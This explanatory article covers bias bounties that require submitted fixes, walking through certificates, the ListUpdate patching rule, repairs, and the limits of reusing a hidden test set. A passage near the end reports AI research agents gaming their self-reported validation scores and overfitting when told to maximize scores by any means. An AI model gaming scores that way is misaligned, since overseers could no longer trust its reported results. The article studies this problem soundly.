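# Bounty submissions that automatically improve the model they expose

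## What a bounty that requires a fix asks for

In a bias bounty, the owner of a machine-learning model rewards outsiders for finding groups of inputs that the model handles badly. The idea comes from software security, where companies pay outside researchers for reporting bugs. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, proposed a stricter kind, in which submitters must also supply a fix that improves the model on the group they report. A program tests the fix on data the submitter has never seen and automatically merges it into the model if the improvement is large enough.

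In one of their experiments, they made such submissions themselves, using 21,918 census records from Oregon. The starting model was a deliberately crude income predictor, a decision stump, which bases its prediction on a single question about a person. One submission paired a function g, which returns 1 for people in the youngest of three age bands (5,041 of the records) and 0 for everyone else, with a small replacement model h, a decision tree ten questions deep trained only on young people's records. On records outside the training data, the tree made fewer mistakes about young people than the current model did, so the program accepted the pair and used the tree for that group.

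An ordinary bounty rewards people for finding a problem and doesn't require them to fix it. In Twitter's 2021 contest over its image-cropping algorithm, for example, human judges read entrants' written submissions, and Twitter was responsible for any repair. According to RetailWire's *Companies place 'bias bounties' on AI algorithms* (2021), a student won $3,500 for proving that the algorithm favoured lighter, slimmer and younger faces.

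### Why ask for both parts

Someone who notices that an income predictor does badly on young people may not know how to train a better one. Globus-Harris and colleagues admit that their two demands are a burden but keep them.

A submitter uses a function, rather than a list of records, to identify where the model goes wrong, so the owner can run the function on fresh records and compare the existing model with the proposed fix on the ones it picks out. If the function captures a real pattern, the improvement appears again in the fresh data. If the submitter wrote it to match only two hundred known records, it picks out nobody in the fresh data and the improvement is zero. A list would not allow this check. Every imperfect model gets some records wrong, so anyone with labelled data could list two hundred of them. The model's error on that list would be 100 per cent, and a "fix" that had memorised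 the right answers would have an error of zero, but the owner could not infer from this how either would perform on the next two hundred people.

Requiring a replacement model also addresses the problem that some inputs are inherently hard. A submitter may correctly report that a face-recognition system does badly on blurry images, but perhaps no model could do better on them, and the owner may then have paid for a report they can't act on. A replacement that makes fewer errors on the group shows that improvement is possible. The program also needs this model to fix the original without an engineer.

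Requiring a fix still means that a submitter who finds a real, fixable failure but can't build the fix gets nothing, and the owner can't tell that case from the blurry images. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would train g from a handful of bad examples, and h from g, which would help with the easier cases.

### The terms, with numbers

The figures below come from a spring 2022 class at the University of Pennsylvania. Globus-Harris and colleagues asked 83 students, in 36 teams, to find improvements to models of census data. One of the most successful teams began with two very large groups in the data.

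| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5238 | 0.4762 | 1 |
| Error of the original model | 0.2866 | 0.2719 | 0.2796 |
| Error with a fix for men | 0.1734 | 0.2719 | 0.2203 |
| Error with fixes for men and for women | 0.1734 | 0.1658 | 0.1698 |

The *loss* measures how bad a single output is on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *overall error* of a model f, written L(f), is its average loss over all inputs, so the original model was wrong for about 28% of people. A *group* is any subset of inputs defined by a function g that returns 1 for members and 0 for all other inputs. Its *weight*, μ, is the share of all inputs that belong to it, and the *error on the group*, L(f, g), is the average loss over its members. The overall error is the weighted average of the errors on men and women: 0.5238 × 0.2866 + 0.4762 × 0.2719 = 0.2796.

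A *fix*, h, is a replacement model that someone proposes for use on a group g. If h has lower error on g than the current model f, the pair (g, h) is a *certificate of sub-optimality*, or certificate for short. The fall in error on the group is Δ = L(f, g) − L(h, g). For men, Δ was about 0.113. Multiplying Δ by the group's weight μ, 0.5238, gives 0.0593, which equals the fall in overall error from 0.2796 to 0.2203. The program measures this product, μΔ, which is called the *gain*.

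Men and women together make up the whole dataset, so after one submission for each, the original model no longer made predictions for anyone. Most of the team's progress came from replacing that weak starting model. Its later submissions targeted much smaller groups. A fix for real estate brokers and sales agents, who make up 0.82% of the dataset, lowered their error from 0.3154 to 0.2905 and overall error by 0.0002.

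A *hidden test set*, or holdout set, is a set of labelled examples that submitters never see. The scheme measures the gain on these examples because models tend to look better on the data they learned from. The class was less strict about hiding its holdout set, because its software reported holdout errors to the teams for every proposal, including rejected ones. Gains as small as 0.0002 therefore deserve some suspicion.

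### When there is nothing left to find

The *Bayes-optimal model* gives each input the answer with the lowest expected loss that the available features allow, but it still makes mistakes. Suppose a group of people have identical census records, and 70 per cent of them earn above some line while the rest earn below it. "Above" is the best answer for everyone in the group, but it is wrong for 30 per cent of them. Recording one more fact about each person might separate the higher earners from the lower earners and reduce the errors, but no certificate can show this because g and h use only the existing features.

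A model is Bayes-optimal exactly when no certificate against it exists. Suppose a model already gives the best answer on every input. Its error on any group g is an average of expected losses that no other model can lower, so no h has lower error than it on g. If a model is not Bayes-optimal, then a different answer has lower expected loss on a positive share of inputs. Let g pick out those inputs and let h be the Bayes-optimal model. Then h has lower error on g, so (g, h) is a certificate.

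The proof shows that the certificate in that last step exists, but nobody could submit it without already having the Bayes-optimal model. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore promise only that the bounty ends with a model that no participant can distinguish from a Bayes-optimal one. They regard this as the best available guarantee because, with realistic amounts of data and computation, nobody can refute Bayes-optimality in general.

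They also work with a tolerance, ε. Fix a collection of pairs (g, h), for instance all the pairs that participants are able to produce. The model f is within ε of optimal for that collection if, for every pair in it,

$$L(f, g) \le L(h, g) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(g)}.$$

Multiplying through by μ(g) shows that the condition means no pair in the collection has a gain above ε. Because ε is divided by the group's weight, the condition permits larger gaps for smaller groups. With ε = 0.01, the error on a group that makes up half of all inputs can be at most 0.02 higher than the best fix in the collection would leave it. The permitted gap is 0.5 for a group of weight 0.02, and 1 for a group of weight 0.01, which gives that group no protection. Some slack is unavoidable because a finite sample contains few members of a small group, but the guarantee is weakest for small minorities, who are often the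 people a bias bounty is meant to help.

### Where the idea came from

The call for bounties came from the field of law. *We need bug bounties for bad algorithms* (Elazari Bar On, 2018) proposed an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" that would offer money and a legal framework to people who audit algorithms for bias. Security researchers had a legal market in which companies invited and paid them to probe their systems, while bias auditors used methods such as scraping and fake accounts and risked liability under US anti-hacking law. The proposal was for a market in reports and did not mention submitters supplying the repair.

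The mathematics developed separately, in research on fair prediction. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) considered a decision-maker, such as a lender, that applies one rule to everyone, while each group of applicants may propose a rule for its own members. If a proposed rule does significantly better on a group than the lender's, it "witnesses" that the lender's rule is unfair to that group, so it is in effect a certificate, though they didn't call it one. They showed how to combine the rules so that, as decisions accumulate, every group does nearly as well as under the best rule proposed for it, even when groups overlap. They also noted that a third party could add a rule partway through.

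Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, moved the problem to a fixed set of training data. In their example, a straight line can classify either of two groups very well, but each group needs a different line. Ordinary training can produce the line that suits the larger group. They instead sought a single predictor that performs nearly as well on every group as the best rule for that group, and they found that the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

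Two teams then arrived at the same way of patching a model almost simultaneously. Tosh and Hsu published *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* in December 2021, and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth followed in January 2022. Tosh and Hsu had in mind medical problems such as lung cancer classification, where a model can reach high accuracy while concentrating its errors on the rarer, more aggressive cancers. They fixed the groups in advance and asked how much data the method needs. Globus-Harris and colleagues let anybody name a new group after the model was in use, which turned the training method into a bounty. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) continues work on the learning problem, focusing on the case where every group has its own perfect rule.

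### Doing well, or doing equally well

A lot of research on algorithmic fairness requires balance between groups, such as equal error rates for men and women. The last row of the table still fails that standard, with error rates of 0.1734 for men and 0.1658 for women. One way to pass would be to make deliberate errors on women until their error rate rose by 0.0076, which would not make any man better off. Blum and Lykouris raise this objection with a medical example, in which requiring balance could worsen care for the majority because there is too little data to treat a minority well. Rothblum and Yona add that with a rich enough collection of groups, trivial predictions or deliberate errors may be the only way to balance them all.

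The bounty instead aims to make the model as accurate as possible for each group. Lowering error for one group need not raise it for another, since the Bayes-optimal model has the lowest possible error on all groups at once. Error rates for men and women may still differ, but the model should not keep errors on either group that somebody knows how to remove, if the gain is large enough to measure.

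This won't satisfy everyone who cares about equality, and perhaps it shouldn't. Blum and Lykouris see a use for balance in criminal justice, where the people concerned may not want an accurate prediction. And if the lowest achievable error is much higher for one group than for another, the bounty can't reduce that group's error any further. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later and larger class competition, suggests that more data or better features may then help.

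Whether the groups conflict also depends on the loss. An average over inputs works because a mistake about one person counts equally in every group to which that person belongs. Blum and Lykouris prove that the aim can be impossible to achieve if each group's error is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. A false-positive rate is the share of true negatives that the model labels positive, so one false positive raises the rate more in a group with few negatives than in a group with many. They construct two overlapping groups that each have a good rule, but no single rule can do nearly as well on both.

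Income prediction is a convenient setting for this kind of bounty because every record in the hidden test set has a correct answer, whereas a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request has no such label. Developers usually look for chatbot failures through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. Globus-Harris and colleagues observe in *Diversified Ensembling* that red teaming finds failures without aiming to fix them. A bounty that required a fix would need a function that identifies the problematic requests, a better way of responding to them, and a trusted way to score the replies. It is an open question whether the scheme can meet these requirements for harmful outputs of generative models.

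## Accepting a submission and patching the model

When a submission (g, h) passes the test on hidden data, the program merges it into the model with a rule that Globus-Harris and colleagues call ListUpdate. The new model, f′, first works out whether an input x belongs to the group. If it does, f′ gives the fix's answer. If it doesn't, f′ gives the answer that the old model f would have given:

$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

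The old model stays inside the new one as a fallback, without retraining, and the next accepted pair goes in front of both. After a few rounds the result is a *decision list*, which tests groups in order, newest first, and answers with the fix attached to the first group that matches. If no group matches, the original model answers. The program may have to evaluate every g, but it runs at most one h, so a long list of elaborate fixes can still answer quickly.

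Tosh and Hsu call their version of the rule Prepend, and researchers still build on it. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) keeps the decision list and still compares the group's weight times the improvement with a threshold, but adds random noise to the comparison.

### Why overall error falls by the gain

Write ḡ for everyone outside the group. The effect of one update then takes four lines:

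$$
\begin{aligned}
L(f') &= \mu\,L(f',g) + (1-\mu)\,L(f',\bar g)\\
&= \mu\,L(h,g) + (1-\mu)\,L(f,\bar g)\\
&= \mu\,[L(f,g)-\Delta] + (1-\mu)\,L(f,\bar g)\\
&= L(f)-\mu\Delta
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits overall error into a weighted average of the error inside and outside the group. The second applies ListUpdate, which makes f′ equal to h inside the group and f outside it. The third uses the definition of Δ. The last line combines the two f terms into the old model's overall error.

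Only the second line requires the model to be unchanged outside the group. Suppose an engineer instead retrained the whole model on examples from a group of weight 0.25 and lowered the error there by 0.08. That would reduce overall error by 0.02, but a rise of only 0.027 in the error on the other 75 per cent of inputs would cancel it. ListUpdate makes such side effects impossible. It also makes h's quality outside the group irrelevant, so a submitter can train h on the group's records alone.

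Globus-Harris and colleagues define a (μ, Δ)-certificate as a pair whose group has weight at least μ and whose fix lowers the error on that group by at least Δ. The drop in overall error depends only on the product of the group's weight and the drop in its error. A fix that lowers error by 0.02 on half of all inputs lowers overall error by 0.01, and so does a fix that lowers error by 0.50 on a fiftieth of them.

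A submitter who has found several small, separate groups can exploit this by submitting them together. Since g and h can be any functions, g can match members of any of the groups and h can apply the right fix to each. The gains add up, so the combined submission may pass a threshold that each group would fail on its own.

### How many updates there can be

Suppose that every accepted pair has a gain of at least ε. After T updates, overall error is at most L(f₀) − Tε, where f₀ is the original model. Error can't be negative, so

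$$T \le \frac{L(f_0)}{\epsilon}.$$

A model that starts with an error of 0.20 can therefore take at most 20 updates when ε is 0.01. The true maximum is usually lower, because the model's error can't fall below the Bayes-optimal error. If the Bayes-optimal error were 0.12, the same model could take at most eight updates.

A finite test set gives only an estimate of each gain. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore set the acceptance threshold at 3ε/4 and show that, with high probability, every accepted pair has a true gain of at least ε/2. This doubles the limit on the list's length. Since no model's loss exceeds 1, the list can have at most 2/ε entries, whatever the starting model. Rejected submissions don't count towards the limit.

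At some point the program stops accepting submissions. The model may then be within ε of optimal, or it may be further away and the participants failed to show it. The owner can't tell which, and how much reassurance the lack of accepted submissions provides depends on who was looking and how hard they looked.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a related standard for models that predict probabilities. It fixes a collection of tests and requires that none of them can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the model's probabilities. If the collection contains every efficient computation, a scientist can't refute the model by observation. A bounty's collection contains only the tests its participants happen to try, which may be far fewer. In the students' 2023 competition described in *Diversified Ensembling*, which lasted about a month, only eleven of the 45 teams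 got an update into the shared model. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that teams had difficulty finding later improvements. The model may have been nearly optimal, or the students may have run out of ideas.

The program can also stop accepting fixes because the data are wrong. If the owner sampled unrepresentative members of some group, the hidden test set has the same flaw, and a fix that would help the real group may show no gain on the test. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't correct this, but they still see some use in the bounty, because if a group's error stays high while many people are trying to lower it, the owner has a reason to collect better data about that group.

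### When one fix undoes another

The derivation covers overall error and error on the newest group. It does not limit error on groups that earlier submitters reported, and an update can increase that error when groups overlap.

For example, a model that is wrong about 200 of 1,000 people has an error of 0.20. Group A has 300 of these people and group B has 250, with 100 in both. The first submission is a fix for A that lowers A's error from 0.30 to 0.20. Its gain is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, so overall error falls to 0.17. The second is a fix for B that lowers B's error from 0.24 to 0.16. Its gain is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, so overall error falls to 0.15.

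The table counts the wrong answers at each stage, assuming that the original model's errors on A were spread evenly over A's members. The last row shows a repair, described next.

| Model | A only (200 people) | Both (100) | B only (150) | Neither (550) | Everyone (1,000) | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀, the original | 60 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 200 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| f₁, with the fix for A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 170 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
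| f₂, with the fix for B in front | 40 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 150 | 0.233 | 0.160 |
| f₃, after a repair | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 140 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

B's fix cuts wrong answers from 40 to 10 among people who belong only to B, but it raises the error for the 100 people in both groups from 0.20 to 0.30. Those 100 people now get B's fix because the program has put B's pair in front of A's. As a result, A's error rises to 0.233, which undoes a third of the improvement from A's earlier fix.

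Globus-Harris and colleagues call this "extremely undesirable" in a bounty. A company that had announced a fix for one group would have to explain why the problem was coming back.

### Repairs and back-pointers

They solve this by treating old versions of the model as fixes. After each update, the program pairs every group already in the list with every earlier version of the model. It then checks these pairs just as it checks submissions from outside. If one passes, the program adds it to the front of the list as a *repair*.

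In the example, the pair (A, f₁) is an ordinary certificate against f₂. A has weight 0.30 and f₁'s error on A is 0.033 lower than f₂'s, so the gain is 0.01. Once the program accepts the pair, all 300 members of A get f₁'s answers again, A's error returns to 0.20, and overall error falls to 0.14. B's error also falls, from the 0.16 that B's own fix achieved to 0.12, because people in both groups now get A's fix, which is better for them, while the rest of B keep B's fix.

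Putting A's original fix back at the front of the list would also have worked here, but that approach can lose improvements made since the fix. Suppose a third submission later damages B. Putting back B's original fix would return B's error to 0.16, whereas using f₃ as the fix restores the 0.12 that B had reached before the damage.

A repair can also cause damage, because it changes the answers for people who also belong to other groups, so the program reruns the whole check after each repair. This process must end, because each accepted repair lowers overall error, like any other update, and takes one of the 2/ε places in the list. Each update produces at most 4/ε² pairs to check, so there are at most 8/ε³ checks in total. For ε = 0.01 that is eight million, though each check only compares two sets of predictions on the same test records.

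Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's explanation of repairs rather than its pseudocode, which, as printed, tests old versions against the model from before the update. In the example, it would compare f₀ with f₁ on group A and miss the damage in f₂.

The list already contains every old version of the model. For example, f₁ is the end of the current list, from the entry for A downwards. Repairs therefore don't need to copy old versions into the list, which would make it enormous. Each repair can consist of a group test and a *back-pointer*, an instruction to jump to an earlier entry and continue from there. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list.

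In f₃, the first entry tests whether a person is in A. If so, the program jumps over B's entry to the original entry for A, which matches, and uses A's fix. A person who is not in A goes on to B's entry and gets B's fix if they belong to B. Everyone else gets the original model. Tosh and Hsu point out that when a group appears twice in a plain decision list, the older entry is redundant, since the newer one has already caught every member. With back-pointers, the older entry may still be needed. Here it supplies the fix for everyone in A, so the owner can't delete it.

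Repairs were common when Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the procedure on 196,966 census records from New York to predict whether someone was employed. They introduced one demographic group at a time. After all the repairs, every young person got an answer from the tree trained on young people. For Black and Native American people, the last repairs pointed to the version created by adding the fix for older people. The whole list in that version was more accurate on each of these two groups than the group's original fix, a tree trained only on its own records.

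The paper's graphs show each group's error falling or staying level after somebody names the group, as the theory predicts. But the authors plotted these errors on the same records the program had used to accept fixes and make repairs, so the curves could hardly have risen. The graphs therefore show that the procedure works as intended on the test set, but not how well each group would fare on new records.

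### Why the protection is approximate

The formal guarantee covers every group in the list. If f_t is the current model and g_j is any of those groups, then with high probability

$$L(f_t,g_j)\le \min_{\ell<t}L(f_\ell,g_j)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu(g_j)}.$$

In words, the group's error is never more than ε/μ above the lowest error any earlier version had on it. If the gap were larger, the group and the best earlier version would form a certificate with a gain of more than ε. The program has already tried that pair and must have rejected it, but with high probability it never rejects a pair whose gain is that large.

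The slack exists because a repair has to pass the same threshold as any other submission. The repair in the example has a gain of 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the threshold of 3ε/4 is 0.0075, so the program accepts it. With ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.015. The original fixes for A and B still pass, with gains of 0.03 and 0.02, but the program rejects the repair. A's error stays at 0.233 and overall error stays at 0.15, although one pointer to a model already in the list would reduce overall error to 0.14. The guarantee still holds, since it allows A's error to be up to 0.20 + 0.02/0.30 = 0.267.

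This does little for fixes that barely passed the threshold. With ε still at 0.02, a fix that lowers error by 0.10 on a group of weight 0.16 has a gain of 0.016, just enough to pass. A later update could raise the group's error by 0.09, and repairing that would have a gain of 0.0144, just too little. The group would lose nine tenths of its improvement, and the program would not repair it. At least the losses can't build up over many updates, because the program always compares against the best earlier version rather than the most recent one.

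A stricter owner could repair every rise in a named group's error, however small, which is how Globus-Harris and colleagues describe the procedure in *Diversified Ensembling*. No named group would then ever get worse on the test set. But the limit on updates assumes a minimum gain from each one, so it doesn't cover tiny repairs. With a loss of 0 or 1, every repair would still reduce the number of wrong answers on the test set by at least one, so the process would end, but perhaps only after thousands of entries, many of which would fit noise. When Globus-Harris and colleagues simulated their 2023 competition again, the model overfitted with a lower acceptance threshold and performed worse with a higher one. They recommend trying several values with trusted users before opening a competition, which is sensible but shows that the theory doesn't determine the right ε.

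### Why the groups don't have to compete

Research on fairness often assumes that making a model fairer requires giving up some accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, describes the usual method as finding the most accurate model that keeps the difference in error rates between groups within a set limit. Meeting that limit can mean deliberately making errors on the better-off group.

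ListUpdate has no such limit. In the worked example, group A's error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and group B's falls from 0.28 to 0.12. Both groups are better off, but the gap between their errors grows from 0.02 to 0.08. For anyone who measures fairness by that gap, the bounty has made the model less fair.

Dropping equality as the goal doesn't by itself remove the conflict, however. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) aim to minimize the highest error of any group, which never requires harming one group just to match another. Their method still has to trade this aim against overall accuracy, because it chooses from a fixed class of models. When each group needs a different straight line, as in Rothblum and Yona's example, any single line is a compromise, and each extra group the owner wants to protect makes a good line harder to find.

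A decision list doesn't have to compromise in this way. If the old model is one straight line and the fix is another, the patched model uses the second line inside the group and the first line outside it, which no single line can do in general. Each accepted submission therefore expands the class of available models. Globus-Harris and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on *multicalibration*, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many groups at once. That work also avoids the conflict by letting the class of models depend on the groups.

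I would put the claim of "no tradeoff" more narrowly than the paper's abstract does.

ListUpdate's guarantee covers only groups already in the list, allows each a slack of ε/μ, and depends on somebody supplying a fix that works on new data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions about the data, no learning method can guarantee a small gap between groups. Even with perfectly clean data, chance in which examples end up in the training set can leave a large gap. ListUpdate doesn't contradict this result, because it guarantees nothing about gaps and can only install fixes that people manage to train.

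### What the growing list costs

The model gets longer with every update. At ε = 0.01 the list can reach 200 entries, and the owner must keep nearly all the submitted code because a back-pointer may refer to any of it. A more complex model also fits its training data more closely than it fits new data. In the census experiments, the difference between training and test error generally grew over the rounds and was larger for small groups. By the final rounds it was almost always below 0.1 and often below 0.05. A difference of this size is tolerable on average but large compared with the gains that late submissions tend to bring.

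The order of submissions also affects the final error. Suppose B's fix had arrived before A's. It would have lowered B's error from 0.28 to 0.16, a gain of 0.03 instead of 0.02. A's fix would then have gone in front of it, and people in both groups would have received the better fix immediately. With ε = 0.02, the overall error would have been 0.14 without any repair, compared with 0.15 when A's fix arrives first.

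Globus-Harris and colleagues tested this on the New York records by introducing the same groups in two different orders. The program accepted the fixes for men and for women in one order and rejected both in the other. The final overall error differed by only 0.0004, and the conference version of the paper calls the final errors "comparable" across all groups. That seems generous for some groups, since the error on Black people, who make up 12 per cent of the dataset, differed by 0.065. In a test set of a fifth of the records, roughly 300 of them got a right or a wrong answer depending on the order of the groups.

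Tosh and Hsu prove that an owner can't always sort submissions into a good order before merging them by using a score based only on each group's weight and each fix's error on each group. They construct two situations in which all these weights and errors are the same, so the score can't distinguish them. Yet whichever decision list the owner picks, in one of the situations some group has an error at least 1/8 higher than its best fix would give. In the example of A and B, the right order depends on which fix does better on the people who belong to both groups, and the overall figures for A and B don't reveal that.

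The order is easier to get right when the groups are nested. In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) study collections in which any two groups are either separate or one inside the other, such as women and women under 35. Their method arranges the groups in a tree and works from the broadest to the narrowest. On twelve census datasets, it consistently matched or beat the accuracy of Prepend, and they suggest that a tree suits such groups better than "a decision list of possibly arbitrary order". The groups in a bounty may not be nested, because submitters name them as they find them. A and B, for example, overlap only in part, so they can't both go in such a tree.

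The program does not protect groups that nobody has named. In the Oregon income experiment, the error on Native people, a category of 552 records that includes Pacific Islanders, rose markedly when the program added the fixes for young and middle-aged people. Nobody had yet submitted a fix for the Native group, so the program did not check it. A small group that a submitter has bundled with others is also unprotected, because the program checks only the average error over the bundle.

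Naming the group afterwards can help, because the guarantee compares the model's error on a named group with that of every earlier version, including versions from before the group was named. If an old version did better on the group, a submitter can use it as h without training anything. But the pair still has to pass the threshold. The Native group makes up 2.5 per cent of the Oregon records, so at ε = 0.01 its error would have to rise by about 0.30 before the program accepted the old version.

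## Checking many submissions on one hidden test set

The program measures each gain on a limited number of labelled records. These are expensive, so an owner will want to reuse the same hidden test set for thousands of submissions. But each result gives submitters a little information about that set, and they can end up with fixes that help only on those records.

### How accept-or-reject answers leak a test set

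Suppose the correct answers for 1,000 hidden records are coin flips, so every model has a true error of 50 per cent. A submitter sorts people into ten groups by something irrelevant, such as the last digit of a phone number, so each group contains about 100 of the hidden records. For each group, the submitter proposes a fix that reverses the current model's answers. If the model happens to get 54 of a group's 100 records wrong, the fix gets only 46 wrong, which lowers the measured error on the whole test set by 0.008.

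A program that accepted every positive gain would accept about half of the ten fixes, and the measured error would fall to about 46 per cent. With 100 groups of ten records each, it would fall to about 38 per cent, but the true error would still be 50 per cent in both cases. An acceptance threshold doesn't prevent this by itself. With ε = 0.01 the threshold is 0.0075, and about a quarter of the worthless fixes for groups of 100 would pass, because chance differences of that size are common in a test set of 1,000.

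An attacker can also improve a score by combining lucky guesses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and then submits their majority answer for each record. With 4,000 random labels, as in the paper's simulation, 500 lists would reduce the measured error to about 42 per cent. The attacker only needs to know whether each list beat chance, so accept-or-reject decisions would be enough, as long as the acceptance threshold stays fixed.

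Honest analysts can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label agreed in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier correctly labelled more than 63 per cent of the holdout records, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

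### CertificateChecker

Globus-Harris and colleagues call their checking program CertificateChecker. For each submission (g, h) against the current model f, it computes the measured gain on the n hidden records:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,g(x_i)=1}\bigl[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(h(x_i),y_i)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, x_i is a record and y_i is its correct answer. When the loss is 0 or 1, the program counts the records in the group that h gets right and f gets wrong, subtracts those that f gets right and h gets wrong, and divides by the size of the whole test set. It accepts the submission if the result is at least 3ε/4. Submitters learn only whether the program accepted or rejected the submission. The program stops after 2/ε acceptances or after U submissions, where the owner chooses U in advance.

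With this threshold, accepted fixes have a true gain of at least ε/2 and rejected ones have a true gain of at most ε, provided that every measured gain is within ε/4 of the true one. The next step is to work out how many records this accuracy requires.

For a single submission chosen without knowledge of the test set, a standard bound on averages gives n ≥ 32 ln(2/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If submitters listed U submissions in advance, the owner would have to divide δ among them, which replaces 2/δ with 2U/δ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and U = 10,000, the bound is 4.1 million records.

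Real submitters react to earlier answers, so they can't write such a list. In principle, though, they could write a plan that gives their next submission after every possible sequence of answers. This plan doesn't depend on which records are in the test set, because submitters learn about the test set only through the answers. If the measured gain is accurate for every submission in the plan, it is accurate for the ones they actually make.

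The size of the plan depends on how many histories are possible. With 10,000 submissions and no limit on acceptances there would be 2^10,000 histories, or about 10^3010, and the required test set would grow in proportion to U. But at ε = 0.01 the program accepts at most 200 submissions, and the positions of the acceptances determine the whole history. That leaves at most U^(2/ε) histories, or 10^800. Only the logarithm of this number enters the bound, which for ε up to 1/32 is

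$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}.$$

Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from measurement precision, and the third comes from the number of acceptances. Raising U from 10,000 to a million increases the requirement by only 36 per cent. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument for SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set until it has given a fixed number of positive answers.

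The owner can safely publish the patched model after each acceptance, since anyone who knows the submissions and the answers could rebuild it. Publishing the size of each accepted gain is riskier. If the owner announced it to four decimal places, each acceptance could be one of up to 10,000 different answers, and the required test set would roughly double. In the 2023 competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues told all participants how much each accepted update had reduced the error. Also announcing the gains of rejected submissions would be much worse, because then almost every answer would carry information.

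In theory, 3ε/4 is close to the best threshold. Let a be the margin for measurement error, so that the threshold is ε − a and every accepted fix has a true gain of at least ε − 2a. A wider margin allows less precise measurements, but it also lets in smaller gains, and so more acceptances. The required number of records is roughly proportional to 1/(a²(ε − 2a)), which is smallest when a = ε/3. The threshold would then be 2ε/3, which would need about 16 per cent fewer records than 3ε/4 but allow 3/ε acceptances instead of 2/ε.

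### What the bound means in practice

For U = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is

$$n \ge \frac{65 \times \ln(400{,}000)}{0.01^3} \approx 65 \times 12.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

labelled examples, which is more than twice the population of the United States. The 2023 competition used about 73,000 validation records to check 6,914 submissions. Repairs make things worse, because they can add up to eight million checks on the same records. Counting those raises the requirement to about 1.3 billion.

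A bounty with 73,000 records could still work, because the bound is a sufficient condition that covers every possible submitter, including one who is trying to defeat the check. The proof is also loose in several places. For example, each acceptance lowers the measured error by at least 0.0075, so a model that starts at 0.20 can have at most 26 acceptances, not 200. Counting only histories with at most 26 acceptances reduces the requirement to about 60 million records, ignoring repairs.

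The proof also allows for every record to contribute a difference of 1 or −1, but most records contribute nothing, because they lie outside the group or get the same answer from both models. The owner could limit each submission to changing the answers for at most 2 per cent of inputs, which can be checked without labels. With that limit, a sharper inequality, Bernstein's, reduces the 60 million to about 1.3 million. That is still 17 times what the competition had, so at this level of precision the owner of such a bounty is relying on how submitters behave rather than on a theorem.

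Experience with reused test sets is mostly reassuring. Researchers have tested image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years. When a team built new test sets in the same way, accuracy was 3 to 15 per cent lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to a shift in the data rather than to overfitting to the old test sets.

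Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents feedback much like a bounty's. After each attempt, an agent learned only whether its model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on new data as agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 validation records, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, a bound based on counting the possible feedback histories guarantees that the measured error is within 2.4 percentage points of the true error at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. The gaps they observed on five classification tasks, some with larger validation sets, were between 0 and 1.9 points.

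If the 2023 competition had used a 0-to-1 loss and accept-or-reject answers, the same formula would have put the shared model's measured error within about 3 points of its true error after 20 acceptances. That is useful for estimating the overall error but far too coarse to confirm a late gain of a fraction of a point.

Automated submitters may be more harmful than these results suggest. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to validation records and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions, in which choosing each agent's final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this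 gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set for both the search and the final choice.

### Other ways to protect the test set

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it keeps the old score. Each success makes the published score harder to beat, so fewer random guesses can pass. CertificateChecker works in almost the same way when the program merges each accepted fix, because the measured gain equals the fall in the model's measured error.

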